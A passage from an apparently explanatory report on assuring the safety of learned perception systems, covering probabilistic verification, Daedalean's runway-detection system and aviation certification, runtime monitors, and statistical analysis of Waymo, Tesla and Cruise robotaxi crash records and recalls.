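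Another approach uses a generator network to represent the variation in images. In the cGAN benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that represent the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network and checks that the estimate is close to the original distance. This avoids the need for a formula defining which images show a vehicle 20 metres ahead, because that condition is now a range of values for one input. Another benchmark does the same for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Its generator takes two numbers for the aircraft's position and heading and two for the surroundings.

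These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. Four numbers cannot describe all weather, clothing and obstructions, and if the generator never produces a half-hidden vehicle, the proof does not cover that case. In the cGAN benchmark, the two networks were also trained together. If they share an error about distance, the estimated distance can match the input distance even though the image is wrong.

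Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, give up on certainty and aim to prove a probability. Their method has three steps:

1. They record how often the perception model makes errors of different sizes in different situations, and turn these records into a range for each probability.
2. A program called a model checker combines the ranges with the known controller and the known motion of the machine. It calculates the lowest chance of a safe trip that is consistent with them.
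3. They collect data in the new place where the machine will operate, and calculate the probability that its error rates lie within the original ranges.

Nobody has to define a pedestrian in pixels, because the method needs only the true state of the world and the model's estimate of it. The result is a guarantee with two levels. Suppose the model checker finds at least a 99 percent chance of a safe trip, and the new data give a 95 percent probability that the ranges still hold. The provable chance of a safe trip in the new place is then

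0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 94 percent

since nothing is guaranteed if the ranges do not hold. Most of the remaining risk comes from doubt about the ranges, so for a failure rate of one in a million, that doubt would have to be below one in a million too. Reducing it that far would take a very large amount of data from the new place.

Peper and colleagues tested their method on an artificial navigation task and on "mountain car", a standard toy problem in which an underpowered car must build momentum to climb a hill. Their model assumes that the conditions affecting perception are drawn independently at each time step, so an error in one frame does not make an error in the next more likely. Detectors on real roads make persistent errors, so the calculated chance of a safe trip could be much too high.

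## A runway detector and the certification of learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators want evidence of safety before a system enters service, and they have detailed rules for what that evidence should be for ordinary software. The best-documented attempt to extend those rules to a learned model involves a camera system that guides light aircraft to a runway. Daedalean, a Zurich start-up, built the system and studied it with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and then with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

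*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, the first joint report with EASA, appeared in March 2020. EASA called it a first major step in defining learning assurance, the process of showing throughout development that a learned component will behave as intended. A second project with EASA, which ended in 2021, applied the same ideas to a system that detects other aircraft.

### From a camera image to landing guidance

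Airliners can land automatically by following radio beams from equipment beside the runway, but many small airfields have no such equipment. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, describe how Daedalean's system uses a camera instead:

1. A neural network draws a box around each runway in view. The system compares the boxes with a database of runways, so it can only mistake something for a runway if the object is close to a real one.
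2. A tracker follows the selected runway from image to image and crops the image around it.
3. A second network estimates where the runway lies within the crop, and how uncertain that estimate is.
4. Ordinary geometry converts the estimate into the aircraft's distance, height, sideways deviation and glide slope (angle of descent).
5. A filter combines the results from successive images.

The pilot or developer can see the second network's estimate drawn as an outline on the camera image. If the outline fits the runway, the guidance will be accurate enough, however the network produced the estimate.

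In March 2021 Daedalean tested the system on a Cessna 182 in Florida, with FAA researchers present. After two flights and 18 approaches, the company reported that the system had performed well and that its failures were minor and well understood. This is encouraging, but even 18 flawless approaches would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 15 percent of approaches fail.

### One image and one flight hour

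A system's permitted failure rate depends on what the failure would do. For large aircraft, regulators usually allow a failure that could destroy the aircraft no more than once in a billion flight hours. For light aircraft with a single piston engine, such as the Cessna, the limit in FAA guidance is once in a million.

Balduzzi and colleagues considered two uses, one in which the system assists a pilot and one in which it works autonomously. One of the most hazardous failures they identified was wrong guidance during landing without any warning. Suppose this could destroy the aircraft, the limit is one in a million per hour, and the camera takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. If a single misread image were enough to cause an accident, the highest acceptable error rate per image would be

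10⁻⁶ / 36,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹

or one in 36 billion. A network that misreads one image in 1,000 would be wrong 36 million times too often.

A single misread image should not cause an accident, because the aircraft barely moves before the next one arrives. Daedalean therefore sets requirements for the whole system, such as a limit on the probability that it fails to detect a visible runway for more than a set number of seconds. Guidance counts as incorrect if its error exceeds a fixed limit or is larger than the system's stated uncertainty can justify. To relate the error rate per image to the target per hour, the developers have to show how well the network works on new images, how errors combine over time, and how often a monitor catches the remaining errors.

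### What learning assurance adds to software assurance

The 2020 report extends the V-model of conventional engineering into a W. In the first half, engineers derive data requirements from the system's requirements, collect and label datasets, train candidate networks and test the chosen one on data they kept separate. In the second half, they convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again there. They also check that they used the data correctly and that it represents the intended operating conditions.

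Balduzzi and colleagues compared this process with DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. Four of its ten groups of objectives, including quality assurance, required no additional evidence for a neural network. The other six did, and these are some of the additions:

| Evidence for ordinary software | Additional evidence for a neural network |
|---|---|
| Source code | Training data, network design and the trained parameters |
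| Automated analysis of the code | Analysis of the network's robustness and its performance on new data |
| Results of test cases | Results on an independent test dataset, before and after the move to the aircraft's computer |
| A report on which parts of the code the tests exercised | A report on which operating conditions the test data cover |

The last row is the largest change. In ordinary software, code that no test has run may contain an undetected fault. A typical network does much the same arithmetic on every image, so one picture of a runway would run nearly all the code but leave almost every operating condition untested. Engineers have to measure coverage of operating conditions instead, which they can do only for the conditions they have thought to list.

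Daedalean left its test images unlabelled until it needed them, so that nobody could tune the network to them. It also reran its datasets on the aircraft's hardware to confirm that converting the network to run there had not changed the results significantly. These precautions are sensible, but they do not show how often the network fails.

### Why generalisation bounds demand so much data

A network usually performs worse on new images than on those it learned from. The difference is called the generalisation gap, and a generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how large that gap can be.

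It is easiest to start with a finished network and n new images, drawn independently from the conditions in which the network will be used. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, there is 95 percent confidence that the true error rate is no higher than

observed error rate + √( ln(1/0.05) / 2n )

For a margin of one percentage point, n has to be about 15,000, however large the network is.

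If the engineers test k networks on the same images and keep the best, that network may have scored best by luck, so 1/0.05 in the formula becomes k/0.05. With 1,000 networks, the same margin requires about 50,000 images. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report on the second project with EASA, warns that developers must carefully control any testing of several models on the same test data, because it can invalidate the guarantee.

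Training is also a choice between networks, and the number of candidates is enormous. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. To get a guarantee from the training images alone, the simplest bound has to allow for all of them:

- A margin of one percentage point would take about 110 billion training images.
- With a million images, the margin would be 333 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100 percent.

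The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every network that training could have produced. There are tighter versions that favour simpler networks, but a separate test set usually gives a more useful figure.

A test set cannot show that the detector meets the aviation target either. To show an error rate of one in 36 billion images, engineers would need to test about 108 billion images without an error. At 36,000 images an hour, that is 3 million hours of landing guidance, which is the testing problem that Butler and Finelli described in 1993. The images would also have to be independent, but successive images from one approach are nearly identical.

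Balduzzi and colleagues derived guarantees from the mean and variance of the network's errors, which are much easier to estimate than the frequency of very rare mistakes. But engineers can infer little about large errors from these two numbers unless they also know the shape of the distribution. An error at least ten standard deviations from the mean will practically never occur if the errors follow a bell curve, but it could occur up to 1 percent of the time if the shape is unknown.

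### Combining images over time

The filter in Daedalean's system reduces random errors. The company tested one version, a Kalman filter, which predicts the aircraft's next position from its motion and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. Measurements with a large stated uncertainty have less influence on the correction.

The benefit depends on how long errors last. Suppose the sideways position from one image has a typical error of 2 metres. If errors in successive images are independent, averaging 100 of them reduces the error to

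2 / √100 = 0.2 metres

If each error persists for a while, so that 20 successive images contain only as much information as one independent image, the 100 images are worth five:

2 / √5 ≈ 0.9 metres

Balduzzi and colleagues measured their system's integrated autocorrelation time, which is the number of images that together carry as much information as one independent image. This improves on assuming independence, as Peper and colleagues had to do in their probabilistic proofs, but the measurement still depends on the approaches in the data. The report includes a picture of a runway with its corners hidden by trees. If trees make the network misplace a corner, it may do so in every image until the view changes, and averaging those images would not remove an error they all share.

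If the tracker loses the runway, the filter estimates the aircraft's position from its previous motion. The system stops giving guidance if the tracker doesn't find the runway again within a short time.

### A monitor and a fallback

Engineers can accept that a learned model will sometimes fail and try to limit the consequences, an approach called runtime assurance. A monitor checks the model or the machine and switches control to a fallback when it detects a problem. The fallback is usually a simple controller that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and they can even prove some small ones correct. It may fly less efficiently than the learned model, but it only has to keep the aircraft safe.

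The monitor must act early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose a light aircraft is descending at 1.75 metres per second, the monitor takes two seconds to detect bad guidance, the pilot takes three seconds to respond, and the aircraft sinks another 10 metres before it climbs. It loses about 19 metres in total, so a warning given at a height of 15 metres comes too late.

A pilot who loses the guidance during landing can usually climb away and try again. An autonomous aircraft would need a controller that can do this without using the faulty runway estimate.

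Daedalean's monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the data used in development. Cima and colleagues consider this kind of check essential, because a performance guarantee holds only for data like those the engineers planned for. Such monitors make mistakes, and Balduzzi and colleagues show unfamiliar images that theirs failed to flag.

Another kind of monitor checks whether the network's outputs are consistent with each other. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) combines predicted uncertainty with a method for detecting outliers. Its network locates known points on the runway, such as the corners, and an optimiser finds the aircraft position and orientation that fit them best. Four corners provide eight image coordinates, but position and orientation require only six numbers, so the extra coordinates allow a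 check. If the network badly misplaces one corner, usually no position will fit all four, but if it shifts all the corners together, they may fit a position that is plausible but wrong.

### What the monitor is worth

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 uses, and the monitor misses 1 percent of those failures. The probability of an undetected failure is

10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

or one per million uses. This looks like an easy way to make a mediocre model safe, but the 1 percent has to apply to the model's actual failures. A monitor that misses 1 percent of deliberately blurred images may miss far more of the images that really confuse the model.

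Suppose 10 percent of the model's failures happen in low sun, which neither the model nor the monitor met in development, and the monitor misses all of them. It still catches 99 percent of the others. The share of failures it misses is then

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.11

and there are about 11 undetected failures per million uses. Even if low sun caused only 1 percent of the failures, the number would double to two per million.

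To show directly that the monitor misses no more than 1 percent of the model's failures, engineers would need about 300 real failures, and the monitor would have to catch them all. At one failure in 10,000 uses, collecting these takes 3 million uses. Testing the model and monitor together for a failure rate of one in a million would take just as many, so measuring the two parts separately saves no time. It saves time only if engineers can produce failures faster than they occur naturally, for example in simulation, and can justify treating them as representative.

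False alarms add another risk. If the monitor wrongly triggers the fallback in 1 percent of uses, and the fallback itself causes an accident once in 1,000 times, false alarms cause

0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵

accidents per use. This is ten times the risk from the undetected failures in the first calculation. Making the monitor more sensitive could therefore make the aircraft less safe, unless the fallback is extremely reliable.

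### Where certification stands in late 2026

EASA divides AI in aviation into levels according to the role of the person using it. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. A system that shows landing guidance to a pilot would be Level 1, and one that lands the aircraft with nobody supervising would be Level 3.

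EASA published its first guidance for Level 1 in 2021 and added Level 2 in 2024. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue that covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning, with comments due by 12 August. Formal rulemaking is separate from this technical guidance and less advanced. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act.

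Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to build the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the first proposal among its recent work, but not the second.

The industry standard for the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning is also late. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it, and it will be numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983. In mid-2025 EUROCAE expected to publish it by the end of that year. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including a report on reinforcement learning, is due in June 2027.

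Without a finished standard, regulators can write requirements for individual projects. The UK Civil Aviation Authority has drafted a special condition, a set of extra requirements for features that existing rules do not cover. Its *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* says current specifications for small aircraft are inadequate for machine learning.

The FAA has funded research, but the Daedalean report states that it is not FAA policy. The agency's 2024 roadmap for AI safety calls for an incremental approach, starting with lower-risk uses. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report covering work from 2021 to 2024, still finds uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment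 System* (2026), which is also research and not an approval, considers a learned runway system at design assurance level A, the level for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

None of these documents names a learned function that a regulator has approved for a safety-critical role in flight. EASA's September paper describes AI assistance for aircrew as something companies are exploring. In Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace discuss what must happen before safety-critical systems can use machine learning. They see a need for it in tasks that conventional engineering cannot easily solve, such as perception in poor visibility.

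The lack of a standard is probably delaying some products, because developers cannot be sure what evidence a regulator will accept. Even with a standard, they would still have to produce that evidence. Daedalean's published flight tests were far too short to show that a system meets the failure-rate target for catastrophic failures, and its monitor could miss unfamiliar images. The first approvals will probably be for functions that assist a pilot who has other ways to find the runway. A much higher failure rate is then acceptable for the learned component, provided that the pilot notices when it is wrong.

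## Waymo's crash record as evidence after deployment

Aircraft developers are still waiting for a certification standard, but Waymo's robotaxis have carried the public without a driver since 2020. Most of the evidence on how often they crash comes from that service. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, according to Waymo, just short of the 275 million miles that RAND's simplest test requires without a death.

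### What Waymo had to go on in 2020

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving with trained operators in the cars. This was enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of minor collisions, but far too little to measure the fatality rate.

Waymo therefore sought other evidence by comparing its cars with people in particular situations. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) rejects comparing the cars only with drivers at their worst, because that test would be too easy to pass. The company instead chose a "nominal safe driver" as its benchmark and adapted it to each operational design domain. It now uses a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. In another study, Waymo ran its software in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when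 it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

Waymo checks each new release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and how the company operates it. Waymo then argues in a safety case that this process leaves no unreasonable risk. The company's safety page gives no numerical limits for these criteria, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are. Outsiders can still judge the results from the crash record, which Waymo treats as a check on the process after deployment.

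### The record to June 2026

Waymo compares its crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the differences Waymo published.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | 1,024 | 183 |
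| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | 58 | 3 |

Three crashes are very few, but the expected number is large enough to make the difference clear. The 95 percent interval around a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is right, the rate of serious crashes is at least 85 percent below it. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and lists it as unknown if it cannot get the report. If five of the unknown crashes were serious, the difference would fall from 95 to 86 percent.

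Waymo's cars do best at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles when 404 were expected. The reduction in rear-end crashes was much smaller, with 88 when 169 were expected, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, an earlier peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers covering the first 56.7 million miles, also found the largest reduction at intersections.

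### The Insurance Institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint released in July, counted 64 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars over 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, had 901,525 crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval from 60 to 75 percent.

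Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate by 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles.

### Which crashes count

Since 2021, US rules have required companies to report crashes of their automated cars, and until June 2025 a crash included almost any physical contact. Human drivers report far fewer of their crashes to the police.

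Teoh and colleagues therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Their answers were yes, maybe or no, and they counted both yes and maybe. The result depends heavily on this choice:

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
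|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those a person would or might report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those a person would clearly report | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is misleading because it compares all Waymo crashes, however minor, with only the human crashes reported to the police. The other two rows depend on the researchers' judgement. As a check, they looked for mentions of the police in the federal data and found them for 68 percent of the "yes" crashes, 42 percent of the "maybe" crashes and 16 percent of the rest. They conclude that their count is probably too high, if anything. This is doubtful because the last group is large, so 16 percent of it is still a lot of crashes. If those shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 82 of the 372 crashes, which would put Waymo's rate about 60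 percent below the human one.

It also matters whether a benchmark counts crashes or vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. A fleet's record counts its own vehicles, so it should be compared with the vehicle rate. If Teoh and colleagues had used the crash rate instead, Waymo's rate would have appeared about 43 percent lower than the benchmark, rather than 68 percent lower.

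All these figures count involvement in crashes, regardless of fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was or may have been the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. If one driver is mainly to blame in each human crash, the human rate of causing crashes is about 4.06/1.8, or 2.3 per million miles. Waymo's is 0.2, about 91 percent lower. However, researchers judge fault from crash descriptions that the companies write. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read such descriptions for 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party. The model identified the automated car as the striking party in only seven. Counts of involvement are harder to distort, and they include crashes that someone else caused but a better driver might have avoided.

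### Which roads and which correction

*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Waymo employees, was the starting point for the company's human benchmark. It used police reports and state mileage data for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where Waymo operates. To account for unreported crashes, Waymo then divides the benchmark's reported injury crash rate by 0.68, because by a federal estimate 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without this correction, Waymo's injury rate would be 74 percent below the benchmark instead of 82 percent.

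Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive, using a method described in *Dynamic Benchmarks*. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown. They average three crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that drives three-quarters of its miles downtown should instead be compared with five, the rate human drivers would average with that mix. If the fleet has four crashes per million miles, its rate is 33 percent higher than the unadjusted benchmark and 20 percent lower than the adjusted one.

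This adjustment seems to matter most in San Francisco. The table compares Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes, with and without the correction for unreported ones, with the human rate that Teoh and colleagues found in the wider urban area:

| City | Waymo's benchmark, per million miles | Without the correction | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
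| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two sources agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco they differ by a factor of 3.6. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the truth there, because Waymo's cars mostly drove in the dense city, while Teoh and colleagues' area also includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars are estimated to have avoided, so the overall result depends heavily on the benchmark used for that city. With Teoh and colleagues' San Francisco rate, corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall injury reduction would be 71 percent instead of 82 percent.

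None of these changes to the benchmark comes close to removing the difference. Waymo would still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

At the national rate used by RAND, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 3.0 deaths over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's cars caused none, the 95 percent upper bound on their rate is

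3.0 / 271.3 million ≈ 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles

which is almost exactly the human average. The mileage is therefore just about enough to suggest that the cars cause no more deaths than people do, but not that they cause fewer. Even this assumes that one rate applies to all of Waymo's software versions since 2020.

The calculation changes if it includes deaths that others caused. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found none up to the end of 2024. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports one death in federal data for June 2025 to May 2026, that of a motorcyclist who rear-ended a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car.

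If that was the only fatal crash, it would be fairly good evidence of a lower rate than the human one, at which the probability of one or fewer is about 2 percent. But neither source covers the first five months of 2025 or June 2026. If there was a second fatal crash in those months, the relevant probability would be that of two or fewer, which is 6 percent. The expected six may also be too high, because about a fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, where crashes are more often fatal, and none of Waymo's 64 did.

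Waymo says it has not driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it does not report them separately. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues have prepared local benchmarks to use once it has driven enough, in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*.

It is well established that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury and airbag crashes per mile than the average driver on surface streets in the cities studied. The size of the reduction is less certain, and a reduction in deaths is plausible but unproven. The record also provides little evidence about the newest software. Quartz (2026) gives a total of just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the cars drove about 50 million in the following three months. At human rates, that distance would produce around 190 injury crashes but only about one fatal crash. Waymo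 could quickly notice a release that caused many more injuries, but it could take a long time to detect one that doubled the rate of deaths.

Waymo's results do not carry over to other companies either. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless fleets in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo's vehicles crashed less often than the human drivers, but those of its rival Cruise crashed significantly more often.

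### Nine crashes in Austin

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, reported nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November, or about 18 per million miles. Because the count is so small, the 95 percent interval for the true rate is wide, from about 8 to 34 crashes per million miles.

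Jacobs compared this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, which makes Tesla look about nine times worse. The comparison is flawed because Tesla's nine crashes include a collision with an animal and one in a parking lot, and police data usually leave out crashes on private property. The human figure also counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles, and covers the whole country. For Austin's surface streets, Teoh and colleagues found one crashed vehicle every 287,000 miles.

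A fairer comparison would count only the crashes that a person would report. In Teoh and colleagues' data, these were 22 percent of the total. If the same share applied to Tesla's nine crashes, two would count, or four per million miles, with an interval from about 0.5 to 14. The human rate for Austin, 3.48, is well inside that interval. The right share is probably higher than 22 percent, because companies no longer have to report the smallest bumps. If all nine crashes counted, Tesla's rate would be five times the human one. The data do not show where Tesla's rate falls between these two estimates.

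Tesla's safety monitors may have prevented crashes, so its software could be worse than its record suggests. But Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that remote operators were driving in at least two of Tesla's crashes. In July 2025, one operator drove up a curb and into a metal fence, which was hardly a failure of the software.

Comparing Tesla with Waymo avoids some of these problems, since both report to the same federal system. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* put Tesla's total at 14 by January 2026. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* repeats an estimate by the news site Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis had driven 800,000 miles, and gives one crash every 98,000 miles for Waymo. These figures imply 17.5 crashes per million miles for Tesla, with an interval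 from 9.6 to 29, and 10.2 for Waymo. Tesla's record is probably worse, especially since its cars had safety monitors aboard, but the interval just includes Waymo's rate.

Tesla's later claims are also hard to use as evidence. In July 2026 the company reported 380,000 miles without a monitor and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). If "notable" means a crash that a person would report, a fleet with the crash rate of Austin's human drivers would have about a 27 percent chance of having no such crashes over that distance. Tesla's newer robotaxi, the Cybercab, crashed eight times in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Nobody can calculate a crash rate from that count without the number of miles driven.

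### Objections to Waymo's record

Waymo chooses much of what the public sees of its safety record. It publishes its mileage voluntarily, and even the IIHS study relied on the company's own figure. In June 2025, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), it refocused its safety page on the most severe outcomes, including the one where its advantage is greatest. Waymo's reply, which is fairly strong, is that it must report crashes by law and that anyone can download its data, including results for minor crashes. An error in the mileage is also unlikely to explain the difference that Teoh and colleagues found, because Waymo would have to have overstated its miles more than threefold to erase it.

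Waymo's injury record also looks better because many of its cars are empty, so there is nobody inside to hurt. Nearly half of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study had no occupants. Across all companies' driverless crashes, Jang found that someone was injured in 44 percent of those with an occupied automated car and 28 percent overall. If all Waymo's crashes caused injuries as often as those with an occupied car, its 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would fall to roughly 72 percent. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes are also down by 82 percent. Empty cars therefore explain little of the reduction in crashes.

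Streetsblog USA (2026) objected that the average human driver is far too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe". Nobody knows how many miles attentive, sober drivers cover, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. If it were half the average, Waymo's injury rate would still be 64 percent lower than theirs. Comparing Waymo only with newer cars changes the result less. In an insurance study of 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars, and 90 percent fewer than recent models.

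The crash record also covers a limited range of driving conditions. According to Quartz, the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because its cars have driven few miles on them, and it paused freeway service in May 2026 to fix how the cars handle construction sites. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides freeway benchmarks for future comparisons. The cities in the comparison have hardly any snow. Waymo replies that its human benchmark comes from the same places, so the cars do not get credit for avoiding snow. That makes the comparison fair where the cars already drive, but it does not show how they would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

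Robotaxis could also add traffic. Their effect on the number of crashes depends on how many of their miles replace human ones, though Waymo argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80 percent to cause a net rise. If half of Waymo's miles are empty, and half of the rest replace trips that someone would have driven, then four Waymo miles replace one human mile. At 18 percent of the human injury-crash rate, those four miles would produce 72 percent as many injury crashes as the human mile they replaced. The reduction would be 28 percent instead of 82, and it would disappear if fewer than about one Waymo mile in six replaced a human one.

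Crash rates leave out other harms. Waymo's figures include crashes in which someone hits a robotaxi that has stopped in the road, but not the delay to an ambulance stuck behind it. They also exclude crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if its driving contributed. After the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". He is right about crash rates, but those data don't include a car illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone. Several recalls have involved dangerous behaviour that a low crash rate did not rule out.

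## School buses, floods and smoke: the situations that testing missed

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, analyses the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

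Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor crash, but here the car dragged a person because its software could not tell that anyone was underneath. Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits over the crash and what it said was the company's initial failure to mention the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to make them stay still after such a collision. It never resumed that service, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

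### What Waymo and Zoox recalled

US companies that find a safety defect in their cars must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if they have already fixed it. For robotaxis, the remedy is usually a software update. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes an early recall, which followed at least seven low-speed crashes between Waymo's cars and gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo finished updating the cars in December 2024 and filed the recall in May 2025.

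The later recalls were for more dangerous behaviour:

| Recall | Fault | Cars | First response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, December 2025 | Drives past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update in November 2025 | More violations |
| Waymo, May 2026 | Slows for floodwater but doesn't stop | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive | Service pauses in Georgia and Texas |
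| Waymo, June 2026 | Enters freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Temporary freeway limits in April | Seven entries on one day in May, and more in autumn after a software update |
| Zoox, July 2026 | May not detect heavy smoke | 105 | Software update in July | Too few events to tell |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Enters closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving | Final remedy still in development |

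### School buses

Drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature conflicted with the rule only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. After stopping for a school bus, a car sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

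Waymo's monitoring identified the first known case, on September 22. In October its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events, and the company updated the whole fleet between November 5 and 17. Police had issued 12 citations by then, but no car had hit anyone.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and The Robot Report says five of them came after Waymo said it had updated the software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another violation, on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The wrong answer came from a person this time, so the November update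 could not have prevented it.

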